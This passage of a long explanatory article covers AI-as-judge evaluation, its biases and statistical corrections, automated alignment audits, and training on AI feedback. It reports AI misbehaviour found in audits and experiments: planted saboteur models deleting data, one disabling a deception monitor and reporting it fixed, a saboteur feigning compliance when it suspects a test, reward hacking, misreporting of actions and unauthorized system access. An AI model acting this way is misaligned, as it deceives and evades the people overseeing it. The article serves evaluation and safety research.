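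By the same rough calculation, GPT-4's 66% agreement with people on MT-Bench in 2023 corresponds to κ of about 0.5, and the 63% between people to about 0.45. The best judges of spring 2026 were therefore no closer to the human votes than GPT-4 had been, probably because the voters disagreed so much among themselves. JudgeBench, whose 350 questions have objectively correct answers, separates the judges much better, with κ ranging from 0.27 to 0.88 and Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, so a judge that is good at predicting preferences may be poor at recognising errors. The results may understate what these models can do, because Norman and colleagues switched off or restricted their reasoning.

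Other studies give a similarly mixed picture:

| Study | Material | Agreement between people | Agreement of judges with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Judge's Verdict* (2025) | 1,994 items, 54 judges | κ = 0.80 | 27 judges at human level |
| *PRBench* (2025) | Expert rubrics, 101 professional tasks | κ = 0.59 | κ = 0.54 to 0.61 |
| *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) | Review of 13 medical studies | Varied | 66% to 96%, median 83% |
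| *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) | Analyses of human rights cases | 0.09 on comprehensiveness | Correlation of 0.16 to 0.33 |

In one of the medical studies, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority 51% of the time. A report of "83% agreement with experts" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many experts there were and how the researchers combined their labels.

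The human rights study also found that three AI judges agreed with each other much more than the people did, at 0.41 against 0.09 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. It concludes that the judges share a pattern of their own instead of tracking human judgement. That may be right, but people who barely agree with each other are a poor standard, and even an excellent judge would correlate weakly with their average. In such a case, the team's first task is to clarify the criteria until people can apply them consistently.

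Choosing a different judge can change results too. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models picked the same winner on 22 of 29 questions, a κ of 0.51. How often a judge's verdict changed when the question was repeated depended more on the type of task than on which model was judging.

### Position bias

A judge has position bias if it favours an answer because of the answer's place in the prompt. Researchers measure this by showing the judge the same two answers in both orders and checking whether its verdict changes. Zheng and colleagues did this with pairs of very similar answers from one model. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts 65% of the time. Claude-v1 did so only 24% of the time, and otherwise nearly always favoured the answer shown first.

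Newer judges do better on average, but how often the order of the answers changes their verdict depends heavily on the material. Norman and colleagues found that verdicts flipped for about 10% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of the harder JudgeBench pairs. GPT-4o-mini flipped on 13% of MT-Bench pairs, but *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports 79% for the same model on a set of long texts. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed little overall preference for either position on MT-Bench. But when it graded summaries for *BayesJudge* (2026), its verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs, and in 794 of them it chose the second answer both times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such pairs on the same material. A team therefore has to test its judge by swapping the order on its own data, rather than rely on a published figure.

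Some flips are random noise. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how to tell when noise is not enough to explain them. Suppose a judge picks one of the two answers with probability p each time, regardless of order. Its verdict will flip with probability 2p(1 − p), which cannot exceed 50%. In the paper's panel of four open-weight models from 2024, verdicts flipped for 55% of pairs overall and for 79% when Gemma 2 was the judge. To flip that often, Gemma 2 would have to choose whichever answer came first about 88% of the time, regardless of content.

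A judge can be highly consistent on repeated runs and still have position bias, because always favouring the same position is consistent. Of the judges that Norman and colleagues ran repeatedly, Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent, scoring 0.99 out of 1, and also had the strongest position bias.

The usual fix is to show the judge the two answers in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins twice, treating any other result as a tie. This cancels pure position bias, but it also discards correct verdicts. On the clear-cut pairs of LLMBar, Soumik found that it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73% to 62%. Combining the swap with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people on MT-Bench from 58% to 70%, partly because the judge gave fewer contradictory verdicts. But the same combination cut Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on LLMBar from 67% to 54%. For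 a comparison of two models over thousands of questions, the team can instead randomise the order each time. Individual verdicts will still be biased, but the bias will roughly cancel out in the totals.

Rubrics can have the same problem, since a judge may favour the score listed first. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests for this by rotating the scores so that each appears equally often in every position.

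### Length and formatting

People often prefer longer answers for good reasons, so a judge that does the same is not necessarily biased. To test for length bias, researchers have to make answers longer without adding content. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a list, had GPT-4 rephrase the items, and inserted the rephrased list before the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each rated the padded version as better in 91% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 9%.

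The evidence on newer models conflicts. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges, and suggest that length bias has become a smaller practical concern. Soumik tested five of the same models on 50 pairs in which the longer answer was mostly filler. In the table, +1 means the judge always preferred the longer or formatted version, and −1 means it never did.

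| Judge | Preference for longer answers | Preference for formatted answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Soumik's test is the better guide here because it separates the effect of length from that of quality, which a correlation over ordinary answers doesn't do. It also covered the opposite case, where the shorter answer was a cut-off version of a complete one, and all five judges preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

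The second column shows a stronger bias that has received less attention, a preference for formatted text. Each pair has the same content, written once as plain prose and once with headings, bullet points and similar formatting. Every judge except GPT-4o preferred the formatted version between 73% and 97% of the time. Two people who looked at 30 of the pairs preferred it only 57% of the time on average, so although formatting may make the text easier to read, that probably doesn't fully explain the judges' preference.

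Formatting bias is fairly easy to reduce by removing the formatting from all answers before grading. Step-by-step reasoning also helps, although it only lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's bias score from 0.76 to 0.60. None of the prompting methods Soumik tried reduced length bias in every judge. Some benchmarks instead use a statistical model to estimate what the result would have been if the answers had been equally long. For the repair explanations, the team could set a word limit or check whether people also prefer the longer explanations that the judge passes.

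### Self-preference

A judge may also favour its own answers or those of related models. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues considered their data too limited to determine whether models favour their own answers. Later measurements also vary widely. *Play Favorites* (2025) found self-preference in the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost none in some older Claude models, and a bias against its own answers in Llama 3 8B. *UDA* (2025) found that judges rated their own answers anywhere from 38% lower to 90% higher than other judges did.

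Self-preference is hard to measure because a judge's own answers may really be better. To address this, Awuni and colleagues collected 9,312 judgements from judges in four families of open-weight models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi). The judges compared answers from each pair of families in both orders. No judge saw its own answers, because a larger or smaller model from the same family wrote the answers that represented its family.

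Awuni and colleagues measured how much AI judges favor their own model family by comparing the support different judges gave to the same family's answers. Across four families, judges gave their own family's answers an average of 6.7 percentage points more support than other judges did. The effect did not shrink when the analysis controlled for which answers people preferred. The Qwen judge, for example, gave Qwen's answers 62% support, while the other three judges gave them 54% on average, a bias of about 8 points. Yi's bias was the same size. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others instead made Qwen look very biased, at 16 points, and Yi look unbiased, mostly because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

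One likely reason is familiarity, since the judges could predict text from their own family more easily. Accounting for this reduced the family effect by 61%, but that doesn't prove familiarity causes the bias, because another property of the text could make it both predictable and appealing.

The best protection is a judge from a different family than any of the models being compared. If that isn't possible, a panel of judges should give each family equal weight. When one judge on the panel came from the same family as a model being compared, 18.5% of the pairwise results differed from those of a balanced panel. A company that can't send confidential outputs to a competitor's model may have to use its own model as the judge. It then needs enough human labels to measure the judge's errors separately for its own models.

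### Correcting the score for known errors

Once the team knows how often the judge is wrong, it can correct the overall pass rate. A judge that gives pass or fail verdicts can make two kinds of error, so it needs two accuracy figures. Sensitivity (se) is the share of truly good answers that it passes, and specificity (sp) is the share of truly bad answers that it fails. If t is the true pass rate, the judge passes a share se of the good answers and a share 1 − sp of the bad ones:

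observed pass rate = t × se + (1 − t) × (1 − sp)

Solving for t gives the correction:

t = (observed + sp − 1) / (se + sp − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI judges. If the judge of repair explanations has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85, and passes 69% of a model's explanations, the true pass rate is (0.69 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.54 / 0.75 = 72%.

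Real judges can be much further off. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge marked 62.1% of GPT-4o's answers to legal questions as correct, while people marked 72.0% as correct. The judge had a specificity of 0.97 but a sensitivity of only 0.85, because it rejected answers that were right but not specific enough. Its overall agreement with people was 88%, but you can't tell from that figure that it underestimated the share of correct answers by about ten points.

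The denominator, se + sp − 1, also shows how much the judge shrinks measured differences between models. At 0.75, a real gain of four points appears as three. At zero, the judge does no better than guessing and the correction is undefined.

The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate for every model. Suppose the team now tests a model from the judge's own family. Its explanations are no better, but the judge is more lenient towards the bad ones, and specificity falls to 0.75:

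| | Unrelated model | Model from the judge's family |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True pass rate | 72% | 72% |
| Specificity | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Observed pass rate | 69% | 71.8% |
| Corrected with a specificity of 0.85 | 72% | 75.7% |
| Corrected with each model's own specificity | 72% | 72% |

The raw scores show a gain of 2.8 points that doesn't exist, and applying the old correction raises it to almost four points. A loop that compares many small changes could easily adopt a model because of such a difference.

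Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case in real data. Two judges graded the answers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions with known answers. Measured against those known answers, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points better. The raw scores from one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. The other judge, Gemma 4 31B, also ranked Gemma 3 below Qwen, even though the judge and Gemma 3 belong to the same family. A judge's error rates can therefore differ between models for reasons other than self-preference, so they still need to be measured for each model when the judge is unrelated to the models it grades.

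Measuring the judge's sensitivity and specificity precisely takes many labels. If people label 200 random explanations and 72% are good, only 56 bad ones remain for estimating specificity. The margin of error is then about nine points, so the drop from 0.85 to 0.75 could easily go unnoticed. The corrected pass rate has a margin of about six points. Lee and colleagues give a formula for this margin and a method for deciding how many good and bad answers to label. They also point out that people could use the same labels to estimate the pass rate directly, without the judge. In the example, this would be almost as precise. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the corrected score to beat human labels alone.

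### Combining a few human labels with many AI verdicts

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) often gives a more precise estimate from the same human labels. It takes the judge's verdicts on a large set of answers and corrects them by the average difference between people's verdicts and the judge's on a small random sample. Suppose the judge passes 69% of 10,000 explanations. People label a random 200 of them and pass 73%, while the judge passes 71% of the same 200. The judge's pass rate on the sample is two points too low, so the estimate for all 10,000 is 69% + 2% = 71%.

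A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the judge gets:

estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on everything − judge's rate on the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the calculation above, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. The method uses the λ that makes the estimate most precise, so a poor judge gets little weight. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85, the best λ is about 0.7, which gives an estimate of 71.6%. The margin of error is about 4.3 points, compared with 6.2 for the 200 human labels alone. Without the judge, people would have to label about 420 explanations to get the same precision. A worse judge reduces the labeling by less, and current judges are often worse than this one. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched only 68% of about 55,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena.

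The labelled sample must be drawn at random from the answers that the team wants to assess. Standard PPI also has trouble when earlier results determine which comparisons people see next, as when a team concentrates its labels on the most closely matched models. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops a version for that situation.

PPI++ did best in Fiedler's comparison too, but it was still inaccurate on the biology questions. With Mistral Large as the judge, it correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8, with a confidence interval from 5.9 to 23.7. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model and making weaker claims when those rates are high or differ widely between models.

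The main drawback of PPI is that every new model needs fresh human labels, whereas the sensitivity and specificity correction can reuse old ones if the judge's error rates are stable. If a loop produces five candidates a night, the team can't collect 200 labels for each. It could use the judge alone to discard the clear failures and save the human labels for the few candidates that reach an approval gate.

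## Using AI systems to test another model's behaviour

In the overnight loop, the AI judge grades only the behaviour that comes up during repair work. A new model might lie about a failed test when a deadline is close, but the judge will never see this if no task in the loop has a deadline. The team therefore has to create such situations on purpose before the model reaches an approval gate. People can do some of this by hand, but Anthropic argues that the number and complexity of possible behaviours now far exceed what researchers can test manually. The company runs automated behavioural audits, in which one model puts another through invented scenarios and a judge scores the results.

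### How an audit works

Anthropic released Petri, its open-source auditing tool, in October 2025. An audit of the repair model would go roughly like this:

1. A person writes a seed instruction, a short description of what to look for. It might ask the auditor to give the target an unfixable bug and a deadline, and see whether it deletes the failing tests.
2. The auditor model invents the details, such as the company, the code and an impatient user. It also writes the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts.
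3. The target, the model under test, responds as it would at work. When it runs a command, the auditor makes up the output.
4. A judge model reads the whole transcript and scores it from 0 to 1 on qualities such as deceiving the user.
5. People read the transcripts with the worst scores and decide whether the behaviour is a real problem.

The auditor also adapts to the target. An overview of the original release, *Petri*, describes an auditor that can change the system prompt, create new tools and roll a conversation back to try another approach. If the repair model refuses to delete the tests, the auditor can return to an earlier point and add pressure from a manager. This makes the audit better at finding flaws, but it also makes the share of bad transcripts a poor guide to how often the model would misbehave in normal use.

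Mitchell reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (2026) that the current version, Petri 3.0, dates from May 2026 and lets researchers adjust the auditor and the target independently. At the same time, Anthropic transferred the project to Meridian Labs, a non-profit evaluator, and therefore no longer controls the public tool that compares its models with those of its competitors.

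Petri suits an open-ended search for problems, while Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, *Bloom*, 2025) measures how often and how severely a model shows one behaviour chosen by a researcher. Rubinlake's *Bloom Assess*, a guide to the tool, describes four automated stages. One agent interprets the researcher's description and any example transcripts, another invents scenarios that might bring out the behaviour, and the remaining stages run and score them. According to Anthropic, fixed tests take a long time to write and lose their value once they get into a model's training data. Bloom helps with this because it can keep producing new scenarios.

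### What the audits have found

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*, Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models and found deception and whistleblowing (reporting apparent wrongdoing to outsiders). Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) expanded the library to 181 seeds. Two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each ran every seed once on each target, producing 362 transcripts per target. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 each scored every transcript, giving 1,086 scores per target.

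Newer models did better than their predecessors on most measures. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results overall, and GPT models were the least likely to take drastic actions nobody had requested. Grok 4 deceived users more than the other models did. Companies have since replaced most of these models, so the results are more useful for judging the method than for choosing a model.

The panel had no judge from Grok's family, while the Claude, Gemini and GPT targets each had one. If judges favour their own families, as Awuni and colleagues found, this could have put Grok at a disadvantage. But Anthropic's researchers also read the transcripts and found that Grok 4 repeatedly acted without asking and then misrepresented what it had done when the user asked. Judge bias can't explain that pattern, though it may have affected the size of the gap.

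The 1,086 scores also contain less information than 1,086 independent scores would, because each scenario accounts for six of them. Suppose only five of the 181 scenarios can bring out a certain flaw, and the target shows it in 10% of those conversations. With two auditors, the target faces these scenarios ten times in total, so the chance that the flaw never appears is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Anthropic therefore treats the scores mainly as a way to compare models. Their absolute level depends on which seeds people chose to include.

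Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to measure four behaviours in 16 models, and found a strong correlation between its scores and their own hand labels. Correlation is enough for ranking transcripts or models, but if a judge rated every transcript two points too severely, its scores would still correlate perfectly with human scores. A team that wants to use a Bloom score as a pass mark therefore still has to calibrate the judge as described in the previous section.

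### Planting a flaw to test the auditor

A clean audit is reassuring only if the audit would have found a problem had there been one. Researchers can check this by training a model to have a known flaw and seeing whether auditors discover it. Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom this way and found that its scores reliably separated ordinary models from intentionally misaligned ones.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They instructed a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, then trained new models on its responses with the instruction removed. The new models would, for example, delete data or break code, but they mostly behaved normally on tasks unrelated to Anthropic. The auditor therefore had to invent scenarios that resembled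 the company's internal work.

The auditing agent, an internal version of Petri, used about 700 seeds to produce about 2,100 transcripts. It also wrote a summary and calculated average scores for each model. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to work out which of five models were saboteurs.

| Model | Sabotage training | Exposed by the agent's summary or averages | Bowman's verdict |
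| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4.5 with internal knowledge | None | Not applicable | Benign |
| The same, trained on documents about Claude's principles | None | Not applicable | Benign |
| Saboteur A | Subtle sabotage of coding and question answering | No | Saboteur |
| Saboteur B | Subtle sabotage of coding, plus invented documents giving a motive | No | Saboteur |
| Saboteur C | Sabotage of coding that does as much damage as possible | Yes | Saboteur |

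Bowman got all five right and was more than 97% confident about the saboteurs. Working alone, the agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs, even though it had found the evidence against the others. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always described the sabotage correctly, but it lost this information when it combined thousands of transcripts.

For example, if 20 of 2,100 transcripts contain blatant sabotage and score 1, while the rest average 0.10 because of minor misbehaviour, the overall average is only 0.109. Bowman found most of the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. In one, the target had to repair a crashing program that monitored other models for signs of deception. The target stopped the crashes by emptying the list of things the program looked for, and reported that the service was fixed.

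The agent did poorly partly because of the choice of models. Even the two benign models misbehaved more than the released Sonnet 4.5, and the agent would have identified all three saboteurs from its scores if it had compared them with that model. But the test was easier because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide their behaviour from an audit. It therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that Anthropic's audit can catch such a saboteur if a person reads the worst transcripts.

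### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. One of the saboteurs showed this awareness when an employee demanded that it deploy another model without authorization. The saboteur reasoned that the request might be a test, and that refusing would earn it trust and more freedom for sabotage later. It checked the employee's claim of emergency authority, found that no such authority existed, and refused. A judge that saw only the saboteur's actions would have given it a good score.

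Suppose a team thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a serious flaw. Its audit catches such flaws 90% of the time and never flags a model without one. A clean result then lowers the chance of a flaw to about 1%. If flawed models recognise the audit so often that the audit catches only 30% of them, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 7%.

Anthropic has evidence that training can produce this problem. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the company's August 2026 report on its own models, describes an experiment in which researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue reward by whatever means worked. The resulting model often cheated on coding tasks. It cheated much less when the researchers presented the tasks as a test for reward hacking, and often explained in its reasoning that passing the test meant not cheating. Presenting the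 tasks this way made no significant difference to the version from before this training.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real work. During long tasks, all six responded properly to warnings, restrictions and obstacles less often in the tests than in real work. The gap was largest for models that often misstated what the test was measuring. For example, a model that misinterprets a test as measuring persistence might continue despite a warning that it would heed in real work.

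Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Saying only that this was a test made no significant difference, but naming the test's objective improved the results substantially, and naming a false objective made them substantially worse. This fits the Opus experiment, where the label also revealed the objective. The findings suggest that any audit could check for this effect with little extra work by running some scenarios again with the objective stated. If the scores change a lot, the original result partly measured how well the model inferred the purpose of the test. The comparison with real work is less certain because the tests may have been harder.

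A model can also wrongly believe that it is in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. As with Mythos 5 in AISI's test, a model that believes nothing is real may have one less reason for restraint.

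Developers can reduce evaluation awareness by making scenarios more realistic. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's moves and requests a rewrite of any that look implausible. Staff also revised the seeds to include more specific background and less obvious temptations. Across ten target models, the two changes together had the strongest effect on recent Claude models, reducing awareness by a median of 47.3%. The classifier alone reduced it by 37.2% and the new seeds alone by 21.7%.

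These figures only count cases where the model stated in its reasoning that it was in a test. Anthropic expects silent recognition to fall too, but has no concrete evidence of how much. Some clues have to stay, because a scenario about abusing unusual authority must give the target unusual authority. Most models misbehaved about as often after the changes. Several took fewer drastic actions, but after reading the transcripts, the researchers concluded that some had probably just overlooked the better-hidden opportunities to misbehave, so a lower score may reflect a subtler scenario rather than a better model.

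Monitoring a model during real work avoids some of these problems. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) combines fixed tests and adversarial audits with monitoring during training and deployment. But monitoring can only find problems after the model has begun working, so a company still needs audits to decide whether to put the model to work.

### How Anthropic used audits in its August 2026 Risk Report

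Anthropic says it has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. These assessments inform release decisions and a broader argument about whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe. The latest version of that argument is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August and covering the period up to 15 July. Its section on misalignment is mainly about Mythos 5 and an unreleased system, Model 2.

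Anthropic divides the risk into three kinds of misalignment and estimates each one as:

risk = probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's conclusion | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known | Expected harm is low | Problems the company has already observed |
| Unknown and pervasive, appearing across many situations | Very unlikely | Alignment assessments, earlier models and the training process |
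| Unknown and limited to certain contexts | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | Mostly experience with earlier models |

Audits contribute most to the second row, because a flaw that appears in many situations should also appear in some of the auditor's scenarios. Audits can easily miss a flaw that appears only in rare circumstances. Mowshowitz points out that a model might show a flaw only when it is confident that it is not being tested. Such a model could pass any number of audits that it recognised as tests. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its argument, that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, but it thinks this awareness only partly undermines the assessments.

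Anthropic rated the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. It attributed the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, but thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Mowshowitz, who would lean towards "medium", notes that Anthropic rates even the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, which is hard to reconcile with a very low total. The levels have no agreed definitions, so neither side can settle the disagreement by calculation. Still, it is informative that incidents, rather than a failed audit, made Anthropic less certain.

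In its documentation for the later release of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again assessed the risk as low rather than very low, citing the August report. Model 2 had a shorter review because the company planned to use it only internally. According to Mowshowitz, senior staff and others responsible discussed evidence that came mostly from earlier versions of the model, before a limited trial in parts of the company with better controls. This approach is practical, but it means that models for public release are reviewed more thoroughly, even though an internal model may have access to the company's own code and research.

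### Claude's review and METR's review

Anthropic also had an instance of Mythos 5 review the misalignment section. It gave the model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or redacted too much of what the company knew. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes. The model began by acknowledging that it was a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models, and judged the section candid and largely faithful.

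Claude made three criticisms. It said that one part of the section was more reassuring than the full record justified. It also said that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Its third criticism was that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident Claude considered among the most informative about alignment, when Anthropic could have published an abstract version. Anthropic published the report anyway, but called the criticisms fair and said that addressing the first two in more detail would have been worthwhile if it had had more time.

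Claude's approval should count for little, because a misaligned Mythos 5 would also have had a reason to give it. The criticisms are more useful because staff can check them against the company's records. The leaked evaluations matter most for audits, since a model may have memorised how to pass them. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is similarly hard to tell, across the industry, whether companies' training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks.

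An outside review by METR followed on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. They could examine the reasoning but had to take Anthropic's account of the underlying audits on trust. METR questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). In March, by contrast, METR had reviewed a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 with an unredacted copy and additional material. It also had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which appeared in November.

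Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and after receiving the company's comments, METR made only minor changes that didn't affect its conclusions. A veto can still distort the public record, because readers can't tell how many reviews a company has blocked. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, could also have requested an external review, but had not done so when the report came out.

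Outside researchers are beginning to get closer access to AI companies' own audits. In November, the research group Transluce published *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which describes a six-week project at OpenAI's offices. Transluce staff will examine how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture behaviours such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

### What people still do by hand

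People still decide what an audit looks for. Anthropic's researchers collect ideas from real incidents, safety research and conversations with colleagues, then draft seeds and try them on a few models. They sometimes include older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily, to check whether a scenario can bring out the behaviour at all. The researchers then read the transcripts and rewrite any seed the auditor misunderstood. For Petri 2.0 they added 70 seeds, including some about models colluding with one another or holding private information that could clear someone of wrongdoing.

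People also read transcripts, but mostly ones that a model has selected. After finding a fourth cybersecurity incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The first stage flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. Reading those at five minutes each would have taken one person nearly 400 working years. The search found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the fourth incident because it left out a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff came across those transcripts while gathering material for METR.

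The Risk Report describes a similar process for 133 million exchanges between contractors and models whose biological-weapons filters were off. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the other 62 and 30 randomly chosen safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Reading flagged transcripts can't show how much the model missed, and the same limit applies to the transcripts that Anthropic's systems flag each week.

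Anthropic has measured missed problems in the system that monitors its staff's use of Claude. A second stage of automated filtering cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185 before a person sees any alerts. According to Mowshowitz's account of the company's tests, in two cases this stage also removed most of the real problems that the first stage had caught.

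## Training a model on another model's feedback and data

When an audit finds a flaw, the team usually has to train the model again. Suppose the repair model deletes failing tests when a deadline is close. People could write thousands of examples of better behaviour or compare thousands of pairs of answers, but another model can do either job faster and more cheaply. Weston and Foerster describe AI judges and synthetic data (training data that models write) as standard building blocks of frontier models. However, training this way can also pass on the other model's mistakes.

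### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, describe the Anthropic method that first made this approach widely known. They wanted an assistant that would refuse harmful requests and explain why, without having people label harmful answers. They started with a model that human feedback had made helpful, but that would help with almost anything. The procedure has two stages, and the first consists of steps 1 to 4:

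1. Give the model a prompt designed to draw out a harmful answer. When asked how to hack into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app.
2. Ask the model to criticise its answer according to a principle drawn at random from a short list, the "constitution". It writes that hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy.
3. Ask it to rewrite the answer to fix the problem, then repeat steps 2 and 3 with other principles.
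4. Fine-tune a pretrained model on the final rewrites.
5. Have the fine-tuned model write two answers to each harmful prompt, and ask a model which one fits a principle better.
6. Train a reward model on these AI choices, together with human choices about which answers are more helpful.
7. Use reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

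The first stage is useful because reinforcement learning can only encourage answers the model already sometimes gives. If the model always explained how to break in, the judge in step 5 would have to choose between two harmful answers.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human labels alone. The comparison was not entirely even, because the researchers had told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, while the earlier human labels had rewarded evasion.

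People still supplied the harmful requests, all the labels for helpfulness, a few worked examples for the prompts and about ten principles. Anyone can read the principles, unlike the tens of thousands of labels that training on human feedback usually takes, which are too numerous to read and summarise. But a badly worded principle can affect thousands of AI labels. Bai and colleagues chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way and thought a wider group should rewrite them.

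### Reinforcement learning from AI feedback

Steps 5 to 7 also work without the first stage, and with AI labels for every quality, including helpfulness. The general name for this is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tested it on summaries, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue, and got results comparable to those from human feedback. The model improved even when the labeller was an identical copy of it from before training. Another version, which used the labeller's scores directly as rewards instead of training a reward model, worked better than standard RLAIF.

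In this procedure, people choose the prompts and write the labelling instructions. They also have to check the results, because the AI labels are only a substitute for human preferences. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Training can raise the score by increasing either quality or bias, so a model can learn to write long answers if the judge is biased towards them.

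### Rubric-based rewards

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), AI feedback began with choices between two answers and has more recently expanded to rubrics, which let developers use reinforcement learning on tasks without a checkable answer.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a strong model turn the reference answer to each medical or scientific question into a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Criteria about avoiding a common mistake had a weight of 0.9. The model in training wrote 16 answers to each question, and an AI judge checked them against the criteria:

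reward = weight of the criteria met / weight of all criteria

Suppose a rubric for repair explanations has one criterion of each kind, with weights shown in parentheses. The explanation must name the cause of the bug (1.0), describe the change (0.7) and avoid claiming tests that nobody ran (0.9), and it should ideally say how to reproduce the bug (0.3). An explanation that meets every criterion except describing the change scores 2.2 / 2.9 = 0.76. If it also claims tests that nobody ran, it scores 1.3 / 2.9 = 0.45. Training then makes the higher-scoring explanations in each group of 16 more likely.

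In practice, Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10. They tried several training signals on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics by doctors:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's mark, with no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
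| Judge's comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
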